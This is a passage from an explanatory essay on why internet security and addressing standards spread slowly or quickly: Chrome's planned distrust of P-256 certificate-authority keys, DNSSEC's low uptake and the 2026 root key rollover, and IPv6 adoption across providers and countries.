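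The rule applies to the keys that authorities use to sign certificates, not to sites' own keys. An authority normally keeps its main key offline and uses it to approve an intermediate key, which signs the certificates for individual sites. A site with its own P-256 key is not at risk if every authority key above it is of another type. AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) reports that a little more than half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 site key. That figure does not measure how many sites are at risk, which Google has not disclosed.

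The haste followed an NSA warning a day earlier that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in use. Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*, notes that Google did not explain why it had singled out P-256. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that someone had broken P-256, at least in the cryptographer's sense of finding it weaker than it was designed to be. Nobody has confirmed this publicly, and a senior British official said there was no immediate threat.

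The deadline is feasible largely because of ACME and short-lived certificates. Suppose an authority issues 90-day certificates and switches to a new signing key on 15 December. Every certificate signed with the old key will have expired by 15 March, and the program on each server will have fetched a replacement without the owner noticing. The change therefore makes work for the authorities (AsiaOne counts more than 60 that use P-256) but almost no work for owners whose certificates renew automatically. An owner who installed a longer-lasting certificate by hand has to find out about the change and replace the certificate early.

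Let's Encrypt has even less to do, because its authority keys of this general kind are already 384 bits long, according to Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026). For comparison, when Google withdrew trust from Symantec's certificates after a series of errors, it finished in October 2018, thirteen months after publishing its final timetable.

This is still only a plan, and Google could postpone it if too many sites are unready. It is also much easier than the original adoption of HTTPS, since it replaces one part of a working system and requires nobody to install anything new. The larger move, to encryption that would withstand a quantum computer, needs a new certificate format, and Google has set itself a 2029 deadline for that, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*.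 Mozilla is also moving away from P-256 but has set no date.

### The objection that a few firms hold this power

Google can decide which websites people may visit without a warning, although nobody elected it to do so. It runs the most widely used browser and search engine, as well as a certificate authority, so it sets rules for its competitors. It can also refuse to support something, as browser makers did with DANE, a scheme that would have let domain owners vouch for their own keys through DNSSEC. When Google tightens a rule, some of the burden falls on people with little say, such as the readers of an old archive whose owner has died.

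The December notice offers some reassurance that Google does not favour its own certificate authority. That authority, Google Trust Services, signs certificates with P-256 intermediate keys. CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027* reports that Google Trust Services has to suspend part of its service while it replaces those keys, whereas Let's Encrypt can carry on as before. One case proves little about how Google would behave if a rule threatened a more important part of its business.

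There is also a good argument for having somebody in this role. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, any of which could wrongly issue one for a bank's site, so the system is about as secure as its worst authority. A site owner who picks a careful authority gets no protection from a careless one. Only the browser makers can stop accepting the careless one's certificates, and if they couldn't, visitors would have no defence.

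More worryingly, others may want to use the same power for their own purposes. By some measures, more than half of phishing sites now use HTTPS, and some observers want certificate authorities to refuse them certificates. Let's Encrypt used to check Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing a certificate, but stopped. Aas and colleagues argue that an authority sees too little of a site's content to judge it, and can only respond by cutting off the whole domain. A news site could lose its encryption over one infected advert. Their argument is sound, although they had an interest in avoiding the work of checking sites.

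Governments might be harder to refuse. In 2019 nearly all of the roughly 792,000 domains with certificates under .ir, Iran's national domain, relied on Let's Encrypt, an American nonprofit and one of the few authorities that would serve them. As browsers penalise unencrypted sites more heavily, losing access to certificates comes closer to losing access to the web. The designers of AI chips could face similar pressure if they controlled a mechanism that every data centre had to keep running.

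Competition protects site owners in their dealings with certificate authorities, but not with browser makers. ACME is an open standard, so an owner who is unhappy with Let's Encrypt can use the same software with another authority that supports ACME. An owner who is unhappy with Chrome can't switch, because visitors choose the browser. That makes it more important for browser makers to give notice, publish reasons and hear appeals. In December Google gave 102 days' notice and clear instructions, but no reason for choosing P-256.

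## When two groups must act and neither is made to: DNSSEC

DNSSEC has had no equivalent of Chrome to force its adoption. Customers don't notice if a domain owner leaves a name unsigned or an internet provider leaves signature checking off. So in 2025 only about 7% of domains had a complete chain of signatures, and about 36% of users' queries went through a resolver that checked them. But where the organisation in charge of a national domain paid sellers as little as 30 cents a year for each signed name, some sellers signed nearly all the names eligible for the payment.

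### One lookup, step by step

Suppose a laptop needs the address of www.example.org, and the resolver it uses performs validation. The resolver already holds the root's public key.

1. The resolver asks a root server, which supplies the addresses of the .org servers and a fingerprint of .org's key, known as a DS record. The root has signed this fingerprint, and the resolver checks the signature.
2. The resolver fetches .org's key and confirms that it matches the fingerprint. A .org server then supplies the addresses of example.org's servers and a signed fingerprint of example.org's key.
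3. The resolver fetches example.org's key, compares it with that fingerprint and uses it to check the signature on the address of www.example.org.
4. If everything matches, the resolver passes the address to the laptop.

If .org has no fingerprint for example.org, a .org server returns a signed statement that none exists, and the resolver accepts the address unchecked, so unsigned names keep working. An attacker cannot make a signed name pass as unsigned by stripping its signature, because the fingerprint in .org shows that the name should have one.

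If a signature is missing or wrong, the laptop gets an error and tries the next resolver, if it has one. A user with one resolver that validates signatures and another that does not can therefore still receive the forged address.

The chain also requires every level above a name to be signed. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of measured users in Ghana have resolvers that can validate, but the national domain, .gh, is unsigned. A bank in Accra that signed its .gh name would therefore not protect users who rely on the normal chain. Signatures that do exist often go unchecked. *An End-to-End View of DNSSEC Ecosystem Management* (2017) reports that only 12% of the resolvers that requested signatures checked them.

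A domain owner who signs protects only the visitors whose resolvers validate, about a third of the total. A provider that turns on validation protects its customers in only about one lookup in ten, but a single decision covers all its customers. That probably explains why validation is more widespread than signing.

### Twenty years to sign the root

A researcher reported in 1990 that attackers could plant false addresses in resolvers. Engineers had a draft of DNSSEC by February 1994 and a proposed standard by January 1997, "and then nothing happened", as Huston put it in a 2024 article for APNIC.

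DNSSEC stalled partly because its first design scaled badly. Each parent zone signed its children's keys and sent the signatures back, so a new key for .com would have required new signatures for every signed name under it. A redesign finished in 2005 stored a fingerprint of each child's key in the parent zone instead. The root remained unsigned until July 2010, so before then a resolver operator who wanted to check a name had to separately obtain a trusted key for that name or for some level above it.

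A reader of Huston's article said that American export controls on encryption software in the 1990s held back DNSSEC, while Netscape found ways around them. The controls may explain some of the early delay, but the United States relaxed them in 2000, ten years before the root was signed.

Top-level domains then adopted DNSSEC quickly. By 2017, 90.5% of generic ones, such as .com, and 47% of national ones supported it. Yet domain owners had properly signed only about 1% of the names under .com, .net and .org. By then, shops and banks had been using HTTPS for two decades.

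### What happened when researchers tried to sign

Most people buy a domain name from a registrar, such as GoDaddy. The registrar passes the details to the registry, which runs the top-level domain. Only a registrar can put a fingerprint into the registry's records, so an owner whose registrar refuses cannot complete the chain.

For *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues bought domains from the 20 most popular registrars, which together handled 54.3% of .com, .net and .org names, and from the 10 registrars with the most names that had DNSSEC keys. They tried to set up DNSSEC on each domain to find out what owners faced, then compared their experiences with 21 months of daily records for all signed .com, .net and .org names.

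Only three of the 20 registrars offered DNSSEC to customers who used the registrar's own name servers, as many customers do. NameCheap turned it on by default, but only for some of its more expensive plans. OVH offered it free to customers who asked, and GoDaddy charged $35 a year. Eleven registrars accepted a fingerprint from customers who ran their name servers elsewhere, and at the other nine no customer could use DNSSEC.

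Handing over the fingerprint was often insecure. Of the registrars studied, 12 provided a web form, and ten of those forms did not check whether the fingerprint was valid. Another seven relied on staff, who took it by email or chat. Four of the seven did not verify who had sent the email, and one accepted a message from an address other than the one that had registered the domain. In a web chat, an employee installed the researchers' fingerprint on a stranger's domain, which would have made that domain unreachable for anyone whose resolver checked DNSSEC signatures. In 2010 the Internet Society's own fingerprint was wrong because someone had typed it from dictation over the phone. One of the researchers noticed the error shortly before the press conference to announce the fingerprint.

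How many times the fingerprint changes hands depends on who runs the name servers. A registrar that runs them can send the fingerprint straight to the registry. If a third company such as Cloudflare runs them, it has to give the fingerprint to the owner, who gives it to the registrar, who gives it to the registry. Chung and colleagues found that 40% of owners who turned on DNSSEC at Cloudflare never finished this process.

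That 40% may include owners who turned DNSSEC on and later turned it off. *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (Misell, Steurer and colleagues, 2025) examined 287.6 million names in April 2025. Among signed names at Cloudflare with either a working chain or a missing fingerprint, 432,000, or 35%, were missing the fingerprint. But 160,000 of those carried a request to remove the fingerprint, and Cloudflare leaves that request in place after an owner switches DNSSEC off. Without them, the share falls to about 25%. If Cloudflare's system worked the same way in 2017, the true failure rate that year was below 40%.

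Price and default settings seem to matter much more than the owner's skill. The table's shares of signed names come from Misell and colleagues, and its 2017 terms come from Chung and colleagues.

| Operator of the name servers | Names, 2025 | Correctly signed, 2025 | How customers got DNSSEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoDaddy | 56.4 million | 0.2% | For $35 a year in 2017 |
| Cloudflare | 27.8 million | 2.9% | By turning it on and passing the fingerprint to the registrar |
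| Google Domains (now Squarespace) | 9.9 million | 45.3% | By default |
| OVH | 2.7 million | 43.9% | Free on request in 2017, by default in 2025 |

In 2017, OVH offered DNSSEC for free, though customers still had to ask for it, and had signed 26% of its .com, .net and .org names. GoDaddy charged $35 and had signed 0.02%. APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017), a summary by one of the researchers, concludes that customers want DNSSEC if it is free. The companies differ in other ways, including where their customers live, so price may not explain the whole gap. But $35 is a lot to pay for a benefit the buyer never sees, and the gap is more than a thousandfold.

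More than half the domain names at Google Domains and OVH are unsigned, even though both companies sign by default. Misell and colleagues suspect that some owners switch signing off because they see it as a liability. Customers may also have registered some of the unsigned names before signing became the default.

### Thirty cents a name

The Dutch registry gives registrars a discount of €0.28 a year for each correctly signed .nl name. The Swedish registry used to give 10 kronor, or about $1.10, for each .se name. Both registries audited the results, which is easy because anyone can look up a name and test its signatures.

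Two registrars provide unusually good evidence that the money mattered. APNIC reports that Loopia, in Sweden, and KPN, in the Netherlands, published keys and signatures for all the names they managed, whatever the top-level domain. That was the harder part of the work, but the signatures were useless unless the registrar also sent fingerprints of the keys to the registry. Loopia did this only for .se names and KPN only for .nl names. Each company used the same software for all its names but finished the job only where it was paid to. Perhaps each also had a better technical connection to its home registry, or more demand from local customers, but payment is the simplest explanation.

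A discount this small would not interest an owner with one domain, but for a registrar with 500,000 names it comes to €140,000 a year, enough to pay for the programming. In the four-number formula, the registrar bore the cost *c* while its customers received the benefit. The discount gave the registrar a benefit too.

From 2009, the Czech registry promoted DNSSEC to the public and offered registrars free training, marketing help and larger rebates for signing. By October 2011, 17% of .cz names, about 145,000, were signed, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011). Nobody can tell from that total which measure worked. Switzerland also offers registrars financial incentives, which Misell and colleagues think probably explain why six of the 20 companies that publish the most records for automatic DNSSEC management are Swiss.

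These registries are gatekeepers within their own domains. Every registrar that sells .nl names must deal with the Dutch registry, so the registry can offer them all the same terms. Its influence stops at .nl, as KPN's behaviour shows.

### Automation, and why .com is still waiting

A registry can remove the hand-overs by fetching the fingerprint itself. The company that runs a domain's name servers publishes the new fingerprint on them, and the registry reads it and updates its records. When an owner replaces a key, the old key signs the new fingerprint, so the registry can check that it is genuine.

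A domain that has never used DNSSEC has no old key the registry trusts, and engineers standardised a way around this in 2024. Suppose example.org uses a name server called ns1.dnshost.net, and dnshost.net already has a complete DNSSEC chain. The hosting company publishes a second copy of example.org's key fingerprint under its own signed name. The registry installs the fingerprint only after checking that the copies from all the name servers match and that example.org would pass validation. The method fails for a domain whose name servers all have names inside that same domain, because there is no separately signed name under which to publish the second copy.

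Registries in Switzerland, Sweden, the Czech Republic and several other countries already run some form of automation, which they could introduce on their own authority. The registries of generic domains such as .com need approval from ICANN, whose job includes keeping these domains compatible. According to an APNIC article from February 2026, the national systems all work but differ in details such as how they check a request and whether a lock on a domain blocks it. A registrar that sells names in hundreds of generic domains would not want a different procedure for each.

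ICANN's security committee therefore listed the questions that needed a common answer, and the internet's standards body has since published guidelines. Under these, a registry should refuse any update that would break the domain, and should tell the owner when DNSSEC is turned on or off but not about every routine key change. If two requests conflict, the latest legitimate one takes effect. The guidelines deal with the technical objections, but the approval is a separate decision for ICANN. That decision matters because .com has 159.4 million domain names, 42% of the world's total.

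Automation alone would not be enough. Misell and colleagues found 3.1 million names with signatures but no fingerprint. Adding the missing fingerprints would raise the share of correctly signed names only from 5.5% to 6.6%. Another 93% of names had no DNSSEC at all, and most of their owners will never ask for it. The companies that run their name servers would have to sign names by default, as hosting companies turned on HTTPS by default once Let's Encrypt had made certificates free. In 2025, seven of the 20 largest of these name server companies did not offer DNSSEC at all.

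### Mistakes are visible and protection is not

Owners and their suppliers have a good reason to hesitate. Misell and colleagues found 640,000 names that failed validation, for instance because a signature had expired, and 15.8 million that passed. About one in 26 names with DNSSEC switched on all the way to the registry was therefore broken. Many of these may be names that nobody visits, but if a working shop's name is broken, customers with validating resolvers cannot reach it. The fault is confusing to diagnose because the owner may see the site working normally while a third of the customers see an error.

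Repairs can be slow too. Resolvers keep a copy of the fingerprint for a set time, often a day, so a wrong one can still cause failures after the registry has corrected it. The new guidelines recommend limiting this time to 5 to 15 minutes around any change, which should considerably reduce the damage from a mistake with almost no downside.

DNSSEC has no visible effect when it works. The browser normally cannot tell whether the resolver checked a signature, so it has to verify the website's identity itself either way. The domain owner cannot show customers that the name is safer, and the provider cannot point to attacks it has stopped. Signatures also make replies larger. DNS was designed for short replies that fit into a single packet, and a resolver that receives an incomplete reply has to ask again over a slower kind of connection.

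### How HTTPS removed much of the need

If an attacker uses a false address to send a bank's customers to an imitation of its website, their browsers now ask the server for a certificate in the bank's name. The imitation cannot produce one, so the customers see a full-page warning. HTTPS makes the false address much less useful to the attacker, though it doesn't prevent it.

Huston suspects that economics, not technical merit, explains why HTTPS and DNSSEC fared so differently. A website that adopts HTTPS bears the cost and gets the benefit, whereas DNSSEC imposes costs on registries, registrars and resolver operators, who gain little from it.

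DNSSEC might have recovered some of its value through DANE, a standard from August 2012. With DANE, a website's owner publishes the site's HTTPS key or certificate in the domain's signed records. A browser looks up the record, validates it and compares it with what the server presents. Because no certificate authority has to be involved, DANE would have removed the risk from careless ones. A 2021 refinement let the server send the whole chain of signatures when the browser connects, which saved the extra lookups.

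Browser makers did not adopt DANE. Huston argues that certificate authorities were by then so well established that switching would have cost too much, and that DANE could have displaced them if it had arrived in the mid-1990s. It must have been even less attractive because more than nine in ten names were unsigned. Browsers would have needed to keep the certificate authorities anyway, so their makers would have had to support a second system long before most users benefited from it.

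Distrust of governments was another obstacle. Under DANE, the registry of a national domain could vouch for a false key, and some of Huston's readers do not trust registries or the states behind them. Shreyas Zare, a defender of DNSSEC, replied that domain owners already have to trust registries, because a registry can redirect a domain to other servers and obtain an ordinary certificate for it. Zare is right, although such a certificate may leave a public trace that the owner can find.

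### The case for giving up

In May 2024 Huston asked whether it was time to abandon DNSSEC, a question he admitted was deliberately provocative. He estimated that DNSSEC checked roughly 1% of lookups by multiplying the share of queries for signed names at Cloudflare's resolver (3.2%) by the share of users with validating resolvers (about a third). The names that Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple use to deliver most of their content were unsigned, and he saw no sign of change. After three decades, he wrote, urging was not going to persuade operators who had weighed the costs and benefits and decided against DNSSEC.

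Readers who replied to the APNIC article made three points that deserve weight. First, mail servers can use DNSSEC with DANE to stop an attacker from forcing a message onto an unencrypted connection, which HTTPS in the browser does not prevent. Second, DNSSEC protects the issuing of certificates. A certificate authority checks who controls a domain through DNS, so an attacker who can forge the answers may obtain a genuine certificate for somebody else's site. Third, one reader pointed out that in some European countries most names under the national domain are signed and most users have validating resolvers, and "it just works OK".

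Huston answered that the low rate of signing proves how little owners value these benefits, but in some cases low adoption reflects registrars' practices more than owners' preferences. Loopia's customers outside .se had signatures that did nothing because their registrar had not sent a fingerprint, and in 2017 owners at nine of the 20 largest registrars could not have signed even if they had wanted to. Another reader gave a stronger argument for Huston's side, that criminals make their money in ways DNSSEC does not affect and would hardly notice if everyone adopted it.

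DNSSEC has since done somewhat better than Huston expected. By the third quarter of 2026, the share of queries for signed names at Cloudflare's resolver had roughly tripled. A few very popular names could account for much of that increase, so it is poor evidence that ordinary domain owners have changed their minds. Huston still seems right that DNSSEC adds little to HTTPS for the average website. But for mail and certificate issuance, dropping DNSSEC would remove a protection that has no equally good replacement, and the countries that have made it routine would save very little by stopping.

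Huston still wanted names to be protected. He suggested a simpler design in which specialised companies would sign each answer on request and send it with the whole chain of signatures, over a connection that can carry long replies.

### Changing the root key in October 2026

The root is the only zone in DNSSEC without a parent to authenticate its new key, so each validating resolver has to obtain a new root key separately. A resolver that misses the change can no longer validate anything, and its users start to see errors.

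The usual way to replace the root key is to publish the new key in the root, signed by the old one. A resolver that has seen the new key there continuously for 30 days adds it to the keys it trusts. ICANN first replaced the root key on 11 October 2018, a year later than planned, because it had feared that too many resolvers were unready. It found no significant number of users with lasting problems. Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root*, agree that users had no major trouble, but found much in the process that needed improvement.

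The second replacement of the root key took 27 months from the publication of the new key in July 2024, and nobody knew how many resolvers were ready. By March 2025, up to 90% of the resolvers that report which root keys they trust had the new one. But APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) reports that a test run through adverts in April 2026 could confirm the new key for fewer than 20% of users with validating resolvers. Huston thought the result improbable and blamed the test, which relies on an error message that prompts devices to try another resolver. The 90% figure doesn't account for how many people use each resolver, while the advert test counts users but can't identify which resolver answered. In *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, Roy Arends of ICANN could only tell network operators that they were responsible for making sure their resolvers kept up with the change.

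The change went ahead on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that the change had finished as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to the Japanese registry JPRS's notice *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated failures in the first days. An administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, so messages had piled up. The owner of an ASUS router found that its software contained only the old key and that lookups failed whenever validation was on.

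Those two cases are typical of equipment that nobody updates. Chrome can give certificate authorities 102 days' notice partly because Google can update the browsers that enforce the rule, whereas ICANN can't update the routers in people's homes. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and to create the next one the same year. The next key will use a different type of signature, and the current type is due to be retired in 2029.

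## When the new system cannot talk to the old one: IPv6

A provider can turn on DNSSEC checking without losing access to unsigned names, but a device that has only an IPv6 address cannot exchange data directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. Adopters therefore keep running IPv4 alongside IPv6. Thirty years after engineers published IPv6, between 42% and 50% of internet users have it, and almost all of them still need IPv4.

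### Why adopters have to run both

Every packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and receiver. An IPv4 packet has room for only 32 bits in each address, but an IPv6 address is 128 bits long. If a phone with only an IPv6 address tries to open a website whose server has only IPv4, the server cannot reply, because its packets have no space for the phone's address. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, points out that any protocol with fixed-length addresses has this problem.

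Arcep (2026), the French telecoms regulator, describes three ways around the incompatibility. With dual stack, a device has both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address and uses IPv6 whenever the other end supports it. Tunnelling wraps a packet of one kind inside a packet of the other so that it can cross a network that handles only the other kind, but it doesn't let an IPv4-only device communicate with an IPv6-only one. With translation, a machine at the internet provider rewrites IPv6 packets as IPv4 packets and back again. Dual stack and translation both use up IPv4 addresses.

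Tunnelling also hurt IPv6's reputation. According to Huston's *The IPv6 transition* (APNIC, 2024), 20% to 30% of connections failed with the first automatic method, 6to4, and about 40% failed with its successor, Teredo. Connections that worked were slower than IPv4, and some people blamed IPv6 itself.

A provider can stop supporting IPv4 only when its customers would not miss it. In 2024, only 47% of the 1,000 most popular websites were reachable over IPv6. Even if that share rose to 95%, a provider that dropped IPv4 without offering translation would cut its customers off from one popular site in twenty, and could lose them to a rival that supported both. Huston expects that the slowest adopters will eventually be too few to hold everyone else back, and that providers will then begin to drop IPv4. The critical mass for dropping IPv4 is therefore much higher than the one for adopting IPv6.

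### Sharing addresses instead

Providers had an easier way to cope with the shortage, network address translation (NAT), which lets many devices share one public address. When a laptop opens a connection to a website, the NAT device replaces the laptop's private address with the shared one, assigns a port number to tell connections apart, and records in a table which laptop is using that port. The website replies to the shared address and port, and the NAT device uses the table to send the reply to the right laptop. An outsider cannot start a connection to the laptop, because the table has no entry for it. This makes it awkward to run a server at home, but most people only use servers run by others.

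A provider can install NAT without anyone else's cooperation, and it works with every website from the first day. IPv6 eases the provider's address shortage only when customers visit sites that also have it. In the four-number formula, NAT's benefit is nearly all *s*, which an adopter gets alone, while IPv6's is nearly all *b*. Websites can share addresses too, because a browser names the site when it opens an encrypted connection. A hosting company can therefore serve thousands of sites from one address.

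NAT does cause problems, and not only for the provider that chooses it. One of Huston's readers explained that when a website receives a flood of requests from a single address, it can't easily tell whether they come from a malicious program or a crowd of ordinary customers. Those customers then have to solve puzzles to prove they are human, or are blocked. Arcep adds that sharing an address can make services malfunction and makes it harder to identify who used it.

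A provider that needs more IPv4 addresses can also buy them. Organisations transferred about 33 million in 2025, by APNIC's count. An address cost just under $10 before 2016 and between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021. The average price then fell to $20.04 in the first half of 2026, 35.7% less than a year earlier (Akdeniz, *IPv4 Market Report*, 2026). In August it was $20.30 (IPv4Center, *IPv4 Market Report*, 2026).

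The price fell partly because the largest buyers, above all Amazon, stopped buying once they had the addresses they expected to need. In February 2024 Amazon's cloud business also began charging customers $43.80 a year for each public IPv4 address, more than twice what an address now costs to buy. According to Ipregistry's *The IPv4 Market at Mid-2026* (2026), the charge brought many idle addresses onto the market.

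The spread of IPv6 also lowers the price of IPv4 addresses. Most applications choose IPv6 when they can, so a provider that adopts it needs fewer IPv4 addresses for its remaining traffic, which leaves more for everyone else. Adoption of a new system usually makes it more attractive to others, but the adoption of IPv6 also makes it cheaper for them to delay.

### One provider's choice at 2026 prices

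Suppose a provider is about to connect 100,000 new households. Each public address has about 65,000 ports, so 32 households can share an address if the provider reserves 2,048 ports for each. Assume that addresses cost $20 each, NAT equipment costs $5 per household, and IPv6 would carry half the traffic, halving the need for both.

| Option | IPv4 addresses | Cost of addresses | Cost of NAT equipment | Total |
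|---|---|---|---|---|
| One address per household | 100,000 | $2,000,000 | None | $2,000,000 |
| Shared addresses, no IPv6 | 3,125 | $63,000 | $500,000 | $563,000 |
| Shared addresses and IPv6 | About 1,560 | $31,000 | $250,000 | $281,000, plus the cost of IPv6 |

Sharing saves more than $1.4 million. Adding IPv6 saves roughly another $280,000, so it pays only if it costs less than about $2.80 per household. A company building a new network may well stay below that, because it can buy equipment that already supports IPv6 and train its staff once. An established company that had to give one household in ten a new $50 router would spend $500,000 before training any staff, so it would do better to wait.

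Higher address prices would hardly change this. At the 2021 peak of $60 per address, IPv6 would save about $3.40 per household instead of $2.80, because each household uses only 1/32 of an address. More IPv6 websites would have a larger effect. If IPv6 carried 80% of the traffic, it would save $4.50 per household, so the network effect is real but worth less than two dollars per household.

The provider can also rent addresses while it decides. Ipregistry gives a typical rate of $0.59 per address per month, so 3,125 addresses cost about $22,000 a year, and buying becomes cheaper only after 34 months. At these prices, an owner who rents out an address earns about 35% of its value each year. Ipregistry interprets this high return as a sign that investors doubt IPv4 addresses will keep their value. That doubt gives the provider a reason to rent rather than buy, but the rent is too low to make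 it adopt IPv6 sooner.

### What happened when the addresses ran out

In August 1990 the engineer Frank Solensky showed the internet's standards body a forecast that one widely used class of address blocks would run out in 1994. Engineers responded by handing out blocks in sizes closer to what each network needed, setting up regional registries to manage them, and sharing addresses through NAT. These measures postponed the shortage by well over a decade. They were supposed to leave time for IPv6, but they also removed the reason to hurry. Huston writes that between 1995 and 2005 the industry put its money into keeping up with the internet's growth.

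Smartphones then brought in billions of devices, which was the kind of growth IPv6 was designed for. But the way the industry paid for 3G networks made it impractical to run both kinds of address on them, so operators put the first wave of phones on IPv4 and later behind NAT. Software makers also held back because they saw no point in supporting IPv6 if computers did not, and internet providers saw no point if no software would use it. The makers of the main operating systems built it in first, but few providers followed.

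The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011, and the general supply for the Asia-Pacific region followed in April. At World IPv6 Launch, on 6 June 2012, several of the largest websites and a number of internet providers turned on IPv6 and left it on. By APNIC's measure, the share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5% in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018.

Two decades of warnings had thus produced almost no adoption, and the growth came after the shortage arrived. The shortage probably helped, though nobody has separated its effect from those of two other changes. 4G networks were spreading in the same years, and they let mobile operators run both systems at no extra cost. IPv6 had also become much better. Guérin reports that in 2009 barely 40% of websites reachable over IPv6 from the United States worked as well over IPv6 as over IPv4. By 2013, 80% did.

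APNIC compares the expected rush to IPv6 with the preparations for the year 2000 problem, which took the industry more than ten years. The comparison is imperfect because a company that ignored the year 2000 problem risked the failure of its own computers on a known date, while a provider that ignored the IPv4 address shortage kept the addresses it had, and its customers noticed nothing. Arcep notes that staying with IPv4 will not stop the internet from working but will stop it from growing. The shortage therefore fell mainly on newcomers and on networks that were still expanding, while the established companies with the most customers and addresses had the least reason to act.

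### Why France has 73% and Spain 10%

Internet providers almost always decide whether their users adopt IPv6, and they often turn it on for millions of people at once. A country's IPv6 share therefore depends heavily on what a few companies have done. The table combines the shares Ford reported in 2026 with APNIC's estimates of how many IPv4 addresses each country has.

| Country | Users with IPv6 | IPv4 addresses per person | What the main providers did |
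|---|---|---|---|
| France | 73% | 1.26 | Four large operators turned it on by default for most customers |
| India | 72% | 0.03 | A new mobile network adopted it and its rivals followed |
| Italy | 17% | 0.93 | The largest fixed-line provider still did not offer it in 2023 |
| Spain | 10% | 0.68 | The largest provider finished its mobile network in 2023 and promised fixed lines |

Scarcity mattered most clearly in India, which has about one IPv4 address for every 33 people, while the United States has nearly five per person. Reliance Jio, a new mobile operator, had no old network to protect, and its use of IPv6 in 2017 prompted the other large Indian providers to adopt it. APNIC says newer companies can often cut their total costs by making IPv6 their main system, which agrees with the worked example.

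Scarcity of IPv4 addresses does not explain the differences in IPv6 adoption across Europe. Spain has about half as many IPv4 addresses per person as France, so it should have had more reason to adopt IPv6. In Italy, the provider TIM had 40% of fixed lines and no IPv6 on them in 2023, according to the Internet Society's *IPv6, Italy Grows but Remains the Tail for Europe* (2023). TIM could have raised national adoption more than any campaign by enabling IPv6 on those lines.

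Spain's largest provider, Telefónica, said in 2023 that it had finished turning on IPv6 for mobile customers and would do the same for all fixed lines by the end of the year (Ford (2023), in *IPv6 to Improve Performance for Spain’s Telefónica Subscribers*). Three years later, the national figure was still only 10%. Either the fixed lines came much later than promised, or many customers' equipment did not use IPv6 even where the network offered it.

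French operators have had more official attention. French law requires Arcep to review the use of IPv6 in its yearly report on the internet, and Arcep has also published a separate survey of progress every year since 2017 (Arcep, 2025). The survey gives results for each operator, so readers can see which ones are behind the national average. By the end of 2025, 94% of home customers on fixed lines and 83% of mobile customers had IPv6.

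Publicity has limits, however. IPv6 deployment on the operator Free's mobile network was still just over 1% at the end of 2024, seven years after the first survey. It reached 50% a year later, after Free turned IPv6 on by default for most iPhones. Publicity evidently did not get Free to do this sooner, and there is no similar country without a survey to compare France with. Most French customers still without IPv6 use equipment that operators would rather retire than upgrade. SFR even removed IPv6 from its copper lines in 2023 because the copper network is due to close by 2030. This may be why the expected end of the consumer transition slipped from 2027 in Arcep (2025) to the end of 2028 a year later.

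Websites and mail servers are further behind. Arcep found IPv6 support on only 38% of the French websites it examined and 25% of mail servers. Here too, one supplier can make a large difference. Microsoft raised the share of French domains on its mail service that supported IPv6 from 0.1% to 89% in two years.

China started later but has moved fast. APNIC measured a rise from 32% of users at the start of 2024 to 54% at the end of 2025. The official Chinese figure for December 2025 is much higher, at 77%, so claims about the country's lead depend on whose measurements one accepts.

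### Orders from governments

The United States has been ordering its agencies to adopt IPv6 since 2005. A later order, reported in eWeek's *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies*, required their internal software that communicates with public servers to use IPv6 by the end of fiscal 2014. The most ambitious order, in November 2020, required at least 80% of the devices and systems on federal networks to run on IPv6 alone by the end of fiscal 2025, with interim targets of 20% by the end of fiscal 2023 and 50% a year later. Ashmore (2021), in *Complete Transition to IPv6 Memorandum*, passed the 80% target on to the health department's offices.

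Running on IPv6 alone was harder than adding IPv6 alongside IPv4. An agency can add IPv6 and leave its old programs running, but to remove IPv4 it has to find and fix every program that depends on it. Agencies had made some progress on adding IPv6. Of the 25 large agencies that Federal News Network reported on, 12 had enabled it on all their internet domains or were doing so.

The deadline passed on 30 September 2025. By October no agency had publicly announced that it had reached 80%, according to HSToday's *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion article by a former co-chair of the federal IPv6 task force. The article infers that agencies fell well short. This is reasonable, since an agency that had succeeded would probably have said so, but it doesn't show how far short the typical agency fell. The admission of failure is more credible because the former co-chair helped shape the policy and still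 supports it.

HSToday attributes the slow switch to IPv6 to old systems, tight budgets, a shortage of trained staff, incomplete products, reluctance to change and weak enforcement. Some equipment sold as ready for IPv6 could carry the traffic, but the security and monitoring tools around it still relied on IPv4. Reluctance to change and weak enforcement reinforced each other. A careful manager would wait, because they would be blamed at once if the switch broke a public service but faced no real penalty for missing the deadline.

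The orders may have helped IPv6 adoption more outside the government than inside it. Guérin lists government mandates among the developments that persuaded equipment makers to invest in IPv6 around 2009 to 2011, after years of poor products. The effect of the mandates, like that of the other causes he lists, is hard to isolate. But a large customer that insists on a feature can give suppliers a reason to build it, even if the customer leaves it switched off.

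The Czech government has instead set a deadline. From 6 June 2032, its departments are to stop offering online services over IPv4. This puts pressure on internet providers, because customers without IPv6 would lose access to those services and complain. But the government also faces the difficulty that browser makers faced with HTTPS. If many citizens still lack IPv6 in 2032, the change would cut them off from government services, and the government will probably have to postpone it. The deadline is credible only if providers have mostly adopted IPv6 by then.

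### Two readings of the halfway mark

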